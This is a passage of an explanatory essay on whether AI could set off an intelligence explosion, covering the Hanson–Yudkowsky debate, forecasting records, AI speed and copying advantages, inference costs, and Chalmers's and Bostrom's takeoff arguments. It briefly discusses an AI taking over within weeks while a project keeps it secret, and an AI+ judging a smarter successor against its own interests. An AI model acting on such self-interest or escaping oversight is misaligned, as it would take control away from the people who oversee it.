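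Yudkowsky's best answer was that Hanson's models treated AIs as cheaper versions of people and left out the possibility of making their minds bigger, faster or better designed. Those changes might matter far more than adding more minds, since four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human. He also pointed out that sharing among AIs would not protect people, because it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep up with one another than that humans will keep up with AIs. Hanson replied that the AIs would still need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would hesitate to undermine these by turning on humans.

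Hanson and Yudkowsky also differed over how much the exact speed of the explosion matters. Hanson described the scenario as a takeover within weeks, but Yudkowsky said his argument would hold equally well if the explosion lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project might keep its secret for the full two years.

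Later progress in AI has contradicted parts of both positions. Hanson said that an AI would have to inherit large chunks of what humanity already knows, and language models do this by training on much of the internet. But he also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data fed into the right architecture, and he admired Cyc, a project that entered common-sense knowledge by hand. General networks trained on ordinary text have come much closer to human-level intelligence than Cyc did. Yudkowsky was right to expect single systems with broad ability rather than many narrow ones, but wrong to dismiss neural networks. He also thought programmers with only partial insight were unlikely to push an AI fairly smoothly towards human ability, and said at the time that it would count somewhat against him if they did.

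Hanson's view on whether one project would pull ahead fits events so far, since several companies are still competing. This gives his view only limited support, because Yudkowsky's prediction applies once an AI can advance AI research by itself.

### Where the two arguments overlap

The case for machine superintelligence and the case for extending the curves both combine data and theory. Kremer's model proposes a mechanism for the population curve, which lets us say in advance what would make growth depart from the curve, as it did when families became smaller. Hanson also relied on theories of how innovation spreads, as well as on fitted growth rates.

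The mechanism argument needs numbers. Yudkowsky (2013) shows why with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time, and at each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the last step, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep climbing, and it did. Anyone who had extended the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again.

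This is a mechanism argument at its best, but Fermi could make it only because he understood uranium well enough to calculate *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. Above 1, the reaction sustains itself. Yudkowsky used *k* as a metaphor for the return an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. If *k* is well below 1, the process dies out. If it is slightly above 1, the result is something like ordinary economic growth at a faster rate, which is roughly the view he attributed to Hanson, and if it is far above 1, intelligence explodes. Nobody had measured the figure for AI, and Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the returns it expected and say which past observations would prove those expectations wrong. This would largely meet a request Hanson had made five years earlier.

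Without a measured return, the mechanism argument supports only the conditional conclusion that AI progress will explode if the returns are high enough. This conclusion is still useful because researchers can tell from it what to measure.

### Extending recent trends in AI

A good deal of current forecasting fits neither description. It extends recent trends in AI itself, such as test scores or the length of tasks AI can complete. This is curve-fitting, but the records are recent and fairly accurate, and forecasters usually extend them by a few years, not by a whole new era. Yudkowsky didn't object to this kind of forecast in 2008, when he said he wouldn't bet against someone who simply extended Moore's law to 2015.

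Trends of this kind can suggest when machines might be able to do AI research, which is the first premise of the mechanism argument. They are much less reliable after that point, because the machines would then be among the causes of the trends.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the previous eighteen months. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

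Forecasters underestimated AI progress most in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with answers that a computer can check. The score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

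Todd's explanation of his own errors shows a weakness in the method. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or give way to the older one. He often guessed halfway between the two, but the faster trend held. He couldn't determine from the data which trend to extend, just as Hanson couldn't determine which of his two curves to use.

"Almost everyone underestimated it" is also a little too strong. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were fairly close, although one for cybersecurity was 20 percentage points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence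 during 2027. They measured progress at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, then revised that measurement to about 75%. AI's contribution to AI research was among the things behind schedule, mainly because they had overestimated it at the start.

Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the same pattern as Todd's comparison in an earlier tournament, so the misses aren't just the result of one unusually good year. Forecasters in that tournament underestimated AI's test scores, and superforecasters underestimated them most. This is good evidence that sceptical forecasters have underestimated how fast AI improves. It is much weaker evidence for an explosion, because forecasters would make the same mistakes if AI were improving at a steady rate that was faster than they expected.

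Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. So far, AI has advanced faster than forecast, while economic growth has stayed about the same.

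## Why could artificial minds be faster and more efficient than human ones?

The mechanism argument depends on machines matching the best human researchers and then far surpassing them. One reason to expect this is that the brain has physical limits that computers don't share. Another is that people can copy, edit and run software in ways they can't with a brain. Bostrom sets out both reasons in *Superintelligence*, but first asks what it would mean for a mind to be much better than ours.

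### Three forms of superintelligence

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Outside events would seem very slow to it. Even at the lower speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take more than an hour to fall. (Bostrom says several hours, but a cup falls a metre in under half a second.) Messages travelling at the speed of light would also seem slow to arrive, so very fast minds that often worked together might need to run in the same building.

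A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation or field of science. Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with our technology and a million times our population. If someone of Newton's or Einstein's ability appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 such people alive at once. Adding minds helps most when a job splits into parts that different people can do and check separately, as in building a space shuttle.

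A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrates the idea by comparing people with animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than we do, and ants live in large, well-organised societies, but none of them has complex language or makes long-term plans as people do. They lack particular brain structures, and being faster or more numerous wouldn't give them those structures. Similarly, some otherwise normal people can't recognise a simple tune because they lack one specialised ability. Bostrom suggests that all humans may lack other useful abilities. A mind that had one as valuable as language would be superintelligent.

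Which form of superintelligence is best depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, which someone working at ten times normal speed does in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. It concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. Quality of thinking may matter even more than speed. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. But any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, and would probably do so sooner than we could.

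### Brains and computers

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. A modern processor goes through about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, while light carries signals between processors at up to 300 million metres a second. Bostrom infers from the firing rate that anything the brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by using billions of neurons in parallel. That works well for recognising patterns, but in many important algorithms each step depends on the result of the one before, so the steps have to run in sequence.

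Slow nerves also limit the size of a brain. If signals travel at 120 metres a second and must cross the brain and return within ten milliseconds, the brain can be at most 60 centimetres across. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system with the same time limit could be as large as a dwarf planet.

The human brain is much smaller than 60 centimetres across, so some other limit must apply first. In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick point to the space that nerve fibres and blood vessels take up, and put the largest effective diameter at 10 to 20 centimetres, roughly the size of our brains now. Developers can build much larger computers by filling one or more warehouses with chips. Size alone doesn't produce intelligence, though, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as ours.

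Artificial minds can also keep more information available at once than people can. People can hold about four or five items in mind. Claude Opus 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, can take in up to a million tokens, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A token is a word or part of one, so this is as much text as several long books. Having all this text available doesn't guarantee that the model understands how it fits together.

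### Why a fast chip doesn't make a fast thinker

A chip's clock speed does not show that AI thinks ten million times faster than people. The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why by estimating how long a model takes to produce one token. A large language model might have 100 layers, each needing at least two large matrix multiplications, one after the other. On the chips the post considers, each multiplication must take at least 100 microseconds to use the hardware efficiently. Two hundred of them take at least 20 milliseconds, so the model produces at most about 50 tokens a second, and the chip's clock ticks more than 20 million times for each token.

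The chip can work on many requests during those 20 milliseconds, which is why a data centre's total output is so large. But each token depends on the ones before it, so extra chips increase the number of lines of thought that can run at once much more than they speed up any single one.

Published speeds are close to this estimate. Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens a second, or about 2.5 times that in its fast mode. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports 78.1 tokens a second for the Chinese company DeepSeek's flagship model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. By that measure, these models think between six and sixteen times as fast as a person. Developers can get more speed by accepting lower quality. The quickest system in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, GPT-6 Luna on its low setting, takes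 0.6 minutes per task. None of the four quickest systems is among the four most intelligent.

The brain also thinks far more slowly than its parts might suggest. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human senses take in about a billion bits of information a second, while a person's overall throughput is about ten bits a second. Nobody has explained why a brain with billions of neurons has such low throughput.

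Much faster artificial minds may still be possible. An engineer who works on AI chips replied to the blog post that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in a network could run the network about a million times faster than a brain. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, this hardware would need roughly 300,000 times as much silicon as an ordinary chip. The post's author doubted that signals could cross so much silicon quickly enough. The engineer disagreed, but didn't expect anyone to build such hardware, because the same silicon earns more when it serves many users at slower speeds. For now, running more copies is the cheaper way to get more thinking out of computers.

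### The advantages of software

Raising and educating a researcher to doctorate level takes more than twenty-five years, and the next researcher takes just as long. Training a large model takes months, but developers only have to do it once. DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion weights, which would fit on a single hard disk at one byte each, and a data centre can load another copy onto its chips in minutes. As Bostrom wrote in 2009, each copy is "fully-fledged" from the start, with everything its predecessors had learned.

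A developer can run as many copies of an AI system as it has chips for. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of daily users at OpenAI regularly got more than 60 hours of work a day out of Codex, the company's programming agent, by running several agents in parallel. Copies can also be easier to organise than people. Human groups waste effort because their members want different things, which a "copy clan", Bostrom's term for a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, would avoid. However, identical programs tend to have the same blind spots, so all the copies may miss an error that a differently trained program would catch.

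Copies of an artificial mind could share what they learn, whereas people each have to learn a technique separately. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that merge their databases every hour, so that each copy gets what the others have learned. Merging requires a common format, which copies of the same model have. Today's models can share knowledge this way only in part, because their weights usually stay fixed while they work. What one copy discovers reaches the others through written notes or the next round of training.

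Software is also much easier to edit than a brain. A developer can change one copy, test it against the original and delete whichever is worse. With a brain emulation, researchers could add neurons to one region and observe the effect. Bostrom points out that seeing takes an enormous amount of computation but feels easy to us because part of the brain is specialised for it. An artificial mind might have equally specialised machinery for programming or engineering. In 2009 he thought such improvements in design might matter more than any gain in processing power or memory.

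People tire after a few hours of hard thinking, and their brains decline after a few decades. A model can work through the night and do as well at the end as at the start, provided it doesn't get stuck or lose track of the task.

### How many researchers could one company run?

Chan and colleagues estimate how large a workforce these advantages could produce. They take the number of tokens OpenAI can generate in a day and divide it by the number a model needs for one day of a researcher's work:

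10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

The half-million-token figure is the average amount models wrote on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the twenty million could be anything from two million to two hundred million.

This isn't the number of copies running at once. At Claude Opus 5's standard speed, writing half a million tokens takes about 2.6 hours, so a copy that never stopped would get through nine researcher-days in every 24 hours. About 2.2 million copies would do the work of twenty million people. (This leaves out time spent waiting for experiments to finish.)

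The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated seven million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI made two estimates of daily tokens, which agree fairly well. OpenAI's chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion, and ChatGPT's traffic implied about 20 trillion.

Converting tokens into workers is much less certain. If a worker gets through 240,000 tokens in eight hours, the human thinking speed given above, OpenAI has the equivalent of 80 million workers. If a day's work instead takes as many tokens as GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length, the number is 2.4 to 24 million. An older method divides the company's computing power by a rough estimate of the brain's, which gives only about 100,000 workers. That method would be the better guide if expert research turned out to need as much computation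 as a brain performs.

All these figures depend on AI being able to do the work in question. Epoch AI says its seven million workers exist only for tasks that AI can already perform. The estimates also count all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, though most of it now serves paying customers. Even so, Epoch AI counts only about 10,000 employees across the companies building the most advanced AI, and not all of them are researchers. The low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate, two million expert researchers, would be about two hundred times as many.

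### Would expert-level systems cost more to run?

Chan and colleagues' main stated assumption is that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. The best evidence on this comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which calculated the cost of running various models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because those models were bigger and reasoned for longer. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of puzzles.

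If this continues, the first expert-level systems will cost more to run than today's, contrary to the assumption. A tenfold increase in cost would reduce the estimated twenty million researchers to two million, and a hundredfold increase would reduce them to 200,000. Costs would have to rise about two thousandfold to shrink the automated workforce to 10,000, the number of people now at the leading companies. At the fastest rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, this would take more than two and a half years. So research could still expand greatly even if the estimate is far too high.

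High costs may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the price of any fixed ability falls quickly once a model has reached it. The rate is disputed. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the ability. Matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, for example, became 40 times cheaper each year. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a rate equivalent to a 64-fold fall each year. Gundlach and colleagues think the higher figures are misleading, partly because they measure the price per token, and newer models use more tokens to answer the same question.

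Better software explains only part of any fall in price. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes similar moves by OpenAI's rivals within weeks, which suggests that competition played a part. DeepSeek raised its prices that August. To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, since sellers can't charge much more for those than the computing costs. After also allowing for cheaper chips, they attribute a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms.

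The threefold figure applies to an explosion driven by software alone. At that rate, a system that first cost a hundred times as much to run as today's would fall to today's cost in about four years. Any automated workforce would also grow a hundredfold in that time on the same chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

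However, the amount of work done doesn't rise in proportion to spending on compute. The investor Tunguz writes that, in OpenAI's figures on its own use of AI, a fortyfold rise in spending on compute bought three times as many hours of work. This doesn't show what an expert-level system would cost, but it is a good reason not to treat tokens as equivalent to hours of work.

### Energy and data

The brain still uses power far more efficiently than a computer chip. It runs on about 20 watts. The H100, a widely used AI chip, draws 700 watts to perform roughly as many calculations per second as the brain is commonly estimated to perform.

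The gap in energy efficiency is much smaller per unit of work than per calculation. Epoch AI's seven million workers would run on the equivalent of about 480,000 of these chips. These would draw about 340 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the data centre. That is 48 watts per worker, a little over twice what a brain uses. The gap narrows because, on Epoch AI's figures, a model does a day's work with far fewer calculations than a brain performs in a day.

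At 48 watts each, enough AI workers to match half the world's labour force would need more than 80 gigawatts, about as much as eighty large nuclear reactors produce. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* also considers AI doing half of the world's work. Its revised model gives a much lower electricity demand than the first version, but still a significant one. The demand depends heavily on how many tokens useful work takes, which few people have measured. Energy seems unlikely to prevent one company from automating its own research, but more likely to limit AI that does a large share of all work.

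Artificial minds also learn less efficiently than people. A language model trains on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and early models were trained on a great deal of arithmetic without learning to add reliably. Copying makes up for much of this, since a developer pays for the training once and every copy benefits. But copying doesn't help if the training data don't exist. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Training a model on its own attempts overcomes this shortage in mathematics and programming, but in biology, checking an attempt often requires a slow and expensive experiment.

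### Many mediocre researchers and one outstanding one

Measuring a workforce in researcher-equivalents assumes that research can be added up across people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticizes the standard economic models of research for making the same assumption. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

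Tadepalli's model distinguishes two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much AI labour a given amount of compute supplies, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Greater efficiency alone supplies more AI labour, but only for tasks that AI can already do, so progress still depends on people doing the rest. If only capability improves, the same supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

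Even a crowd of very able researchers might achieve less than MegaEarth suggests. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that Europe produced Newton with under 200 million people in 1700, while today's far larger number of trained composers hasn't produced a thousand Mozarts. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, since nobody can read or even notice most of what other researchers publish. A graphene researcher replied that the easy discoveries run out. The first experiments on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, won a Nobel Prize and were simple enough for many laboratories to have done, but within a few years publishable results required extremely difficult work. Both explanations fit the history, and under either one the millionth researcher would contribute less than the first.

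Chan and colleagues note that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, then an AI that improves from mediocre to brilliant adds far more to research than one would expect from counting workers. Outstanding human researchers are rare, and nobody knows how to produce them on demand, but a company that trained one artificial researcher of that quality could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

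## What would an intelligence explosion require?

Even millions of fast, cheap artificial researchers might not set off an intelligence explosion. They could run out of improvements to make, or make AI better at everything except AI research. The hypothesis needs four conditions to hold:

1. Machines can do the work of AI research.
2. A machine that does this work better than its designers can build a successor that does it better still.
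3. The gains continue over many rounds before they fade.
4. The gains carry over from AI research to intelligence in general.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. If only the first holds, the only result is cheaper research for AI companies. If only the fourth fails, the result is a machine that is superb at designing AI but ordinary at everything else. Each round also has to be short. A process that met all four conditions but took ten years per round could end in superintelligence, but it would be too slow to count as an explosion.

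### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Good's argument ran these conditions together. In 2010 Chalmers set the argument out step by step, using three levels of ability. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
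2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these cautious timeframes to make his conclusion easier to defend, so the argument could succeed without an explosion.

He gives two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to build something that does what it does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster.

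Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has the same problem, since making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The leading systems all come from machine learning, so this premise is now the easiest of the three to accept.

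The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Chalmers assumes that if people build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. He calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In a later reply to critics, which Yudkowsky quotes, he called it "the key issue".

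If the thesis holds, 49 rounds of 10% gains produce a machine more than a hundred times as intelligent as its first designers. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, however many rounds follow. Both sequences begin with a 10% gain, so a successful first round is almost no evidence of which one we are in.

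Chalmers defends the thesis with a single example. Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but he designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad has two good replies. First, the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large returns last. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without designing any computers, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

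That leaves the thesis without much support, but Chalmers points out that it only needs to hold for one type of AI system, and for enough rounds to get well beyond human ability. Only evidence from AI research can show whether it holds for fifty rounds of that research.

### Intelligence in general

Chalmers thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion works even if intelligence is not a single quantity, as some people suspect. The argument needs one ability such that a system with more of it can build a system with still more. Programming is a plausible candidate. The argument also needs that ability to be linked to the abilities people care about, such as doing science, waging war or making peace.

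The link between skill in design and other traits can be quite loose. A brilliant programmer who is a poor biologist may still be able to write a program that is good at biology. Chalmers applies this to happiness too. Nobody would expect skill in design to make a system happy, but it might help the system create others that are.

The strength of these links is an open question. People who are good at mathematics tend to be good at other intellectual work too, but this pattern may not hold for machines, which could have one ability and almost none of the other. If the links are weak, an explosion in programming ability would still transform software but might barely affect progress in medicine or diplomacy.

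### What could stop a capable machine

All three of Chalmers's premises carry the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or money, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition narrow. If it covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument would amount to the trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

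Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or might build an AI+ that has no motivation to create successors. An AI+ might also conclude that a more intelligent successor would be against its interests. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

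### Effort divided by resistance

Chalmers's argument says little about speed. Bostrom took up that question in *Superintelligence*, where he calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, and he explains why with a simple relation:

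rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Nobody has units for any of these quantities, so the relation between them can't be tested and doesn't predict anything by itself. It is useful because it separates two ways to get fast progress, which are more optimisation power and lower recalcitrance.

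At first, people do nearly all the work of improving the system. As the system improves, it does more of this work itself, and at some point it contributes more than everyone else does. Bostrom calls this point the crossover. After it, each gain in intelligence noticeably increases the effort that goes into the next one.

Most useful technology is far from this point. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives an example in *Superintelligence 6*. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. The improvement saves them only 0.05% of their working time, so their next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. For the feedback to matter, Google's products would have to do most of the work at Google.

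A worked case shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Call the system's intelligence I and start it at 1. Let outside researchers supply one unit of effort at all times, and let the system supply I units. It therefore begins exactly at the crossover, doing half the work. If recalcitrance is constant, then

rate of improvement = c × (1 + I)

where c is a constant, set here so that intelligence eventually doubles every eighteen months. If recalcitrance instead falls as the system gets more intelligent, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve, then

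rate of improvement = c × (1 + I) × I

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) adds a third possibility, in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence. The extra effort and extra difficulty then almost cancel, and intelligence ends up growing by a fixed amount each month. All three cases in the table start at the same rate.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance... | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
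|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion | 15 months | about 2,150 years |
| stays constant | 11 months | about 13 years |
| falls in proportion | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |

In the last case, intelligence becomes infinite at eighteen months. Thorstad reports the same date and doubling time from Bostrom's own model. With constant recalcitrance, growth is only exponential. Benthall counts that as an explosion, but most writers on the subject mean something faster.

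The three cases differ by a factor of two at the first doubling and by more than a thousand later. With measurements as rough as those we have for AI, someone who watched only the first doubling could easily mistake one case for another.

### Is recalcitrance likely to be low?

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. Researchers might be missing a single insight, and finding it could take AI from well below human level to well above it. A general reasoning ability might also improve for years without visible effect, because specialised methods still give better answers, and then suddenly overtake those methods. We may also overestimate the gap between a village idiot and Einstein, which is small compared with the gap between either of them and a mouse. An AI that has taken decades to reach the village idiot's level might therefore pass Einstein's soon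 afterwards.

Bostrom also expects easy gains from existing resources. A machine that could read as well as a person, but far faster, could absorb everything in the world's libraries. If it ran on modest hardware, its owners could buy more of it.

Grace thinks this case is weak. The arguments about hidden progress and misjudged distance explain how we might mistake low recalcitrance for high, but they don't show that it will be low. A single missing insight is possible, but large projects rarely depend on one, and the same could be said of any technology. Libraries and spare hardware would each give only one boost, and Grace expects developers to use up both long before AI reaches human level.

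She has turned out to be right on this last point. Developers trained language models on much of the internet while the models were still far below expert level, and they spent heavily on chips as soon as it was clear that more chips helped.

That leaves rising effort as the main reason to expect a fast takeoff. Bostrom thinks that AI will attract much more money and talent once it gets close to human level, and that the system's own work will then drive most of its improvement. Grace looked for a precedent in renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply after the oil crisis of 1979. She found surprisingly little effect on measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. A brief look at one technology doesn't prove much. But she is right that many projects attract more effort without ever supplying most of their own inputs, and that Bostrom gives no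 estimate of how far away the crossover is. She concludes that he hasn't shown a fast takeoff to be likely, without ruling one out.

Benthall goes further and argues that recalcitrance must become very high. He also writes that Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility, but Bostrom does say that the easiest improvements often come first. Much of intelligence is prediction, and a system can predict better in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better assumptions, but without evidence it has no way to choose them. Or it can collect more data, which depends on the outside world.

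These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that they are close. Perfectly accurate prediction from all the available data is far beyond any existing computer or brain, so a system could improve enormously before it reached that limit. His point about data is more serious, because a machine can't use reasoning alone to get the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

### Three ways for AI to improve AI

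The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how long each round of improvement takes as well as how much it gains. In the Chicago reactor of 1942, for example, Yudkowsky notes that each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Most of these appeared almost at once, but about 0.6% came from slower decays. The reaction would have died out without these delayed neutrons, so they limited its speed, and it doubled every two minutes. If each neutron had led on average to 1.0006 immediate ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as quickly.

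AI can feed back into its own development through software, chip design and chip production. Software is the fastest of these. A cheaper way to run a model can bring benefits within days, and a new training method can do so within months.

An AI might do its part of chip design very quickly, but manufacturing still adds months to each round. When people did all the designing, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

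Chip production is the slowest of the three, with each round of expansion taking years. Making more chips than existing factories can produce requires new factories, which first need machines to equip them and power to run them. Thorstad lists mining, construction and energy supply among the steps in this process that nobody could make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to begin with its software, because software can be changed quickly and quick gains can be reinvested sooner. Similarly, an investment that returns 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold in a year. Buying or renting existing computers is nearly as quick as changing software, but only until the supply runs out.

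Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that software improvements alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even if the amount of hardware never grew. Long training runs would slow this down, but they could get shorter as better algorithms made training more efficient.

If software improvements ran out early, the other two channels could still produce an acceleration, but only as fast as factories could be built and run. The change might be dramatic over twenty years, and governments would have far more time to react than in a software explosion.

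### The evidence from human evolution

The evolution of the human brain is the only known case of general intelligence rising from well below our level to our level. Yudkowsky argues from this case that recalcitrance did not increase as intelligence rose. On the usual dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If each step had been much harder than the one before, the later stage should have taken far longer than the earlier one.

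The size of our brains also suggests that the returns to greater intelligence did not fall steeply. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation made it more efficient, a smaller brain could have done the same amount of thinking on less food. Instead brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so additional thinking must still have been worth the energy. Yudkowsky also thinks that if returns had been falling steeply, other species would have nearly caught up with us. Many species are poisonous and none dominates the others through better poison, but humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence.

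Natural selection achieved this by a very poor method. By Yudkowsky's calculation, a mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population of half a million, and takes about 875 generations when it does. Natural selection also can't plan ahead. It has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because a half-finished wheel is useless, whereas an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work towards it. So if blind selection kept getting good returns under fairly steady pressure, a designer that improves its own design ability should do much better.

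Selection for intelligence may not have been steady, though. Intelligence probably mattered more for survival once our ancestors came to depend on it, and stronger selection could hide any increase in the difficulty of improving the brain. Yudkowsky accepts that selection almost certainly increased, but replies that mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread, so the benefit from each mutation that did spread can't have fallen very far.

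A harder objection is that our lead over chimpanzees may come mostly from language. Once people could pass on what they knew, knowledge built up over generations, and a species can cross that threshold only once. If so, we shouldn't expect a more intelligent machine to make another leap of the same size. Yudkowsky answers that we may have only just crossed the threshold, because we still have to put everything into words and teach it again to every child, while AIs could copy a complete skill from one to another. He admits that this might bring much smaller gains than language did, and he leaves the matter open.

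The evolutionary argument does refute one common claim, that each equal step in intelligence always needs exponentially more hardware. A brain four times as large, and better organised, was enough to get from an ape to a human. This is good evidence that no steep barrier lies just below human level, but much weaker evidence about higher levels, which natural selection has never reached. The argument also measures success by surviving offspring, and nobody knows how that translates into success at AI research.

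### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad mainly questions how long the gains would last. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sensible idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. But he denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is hundreds or thousands of times our own.

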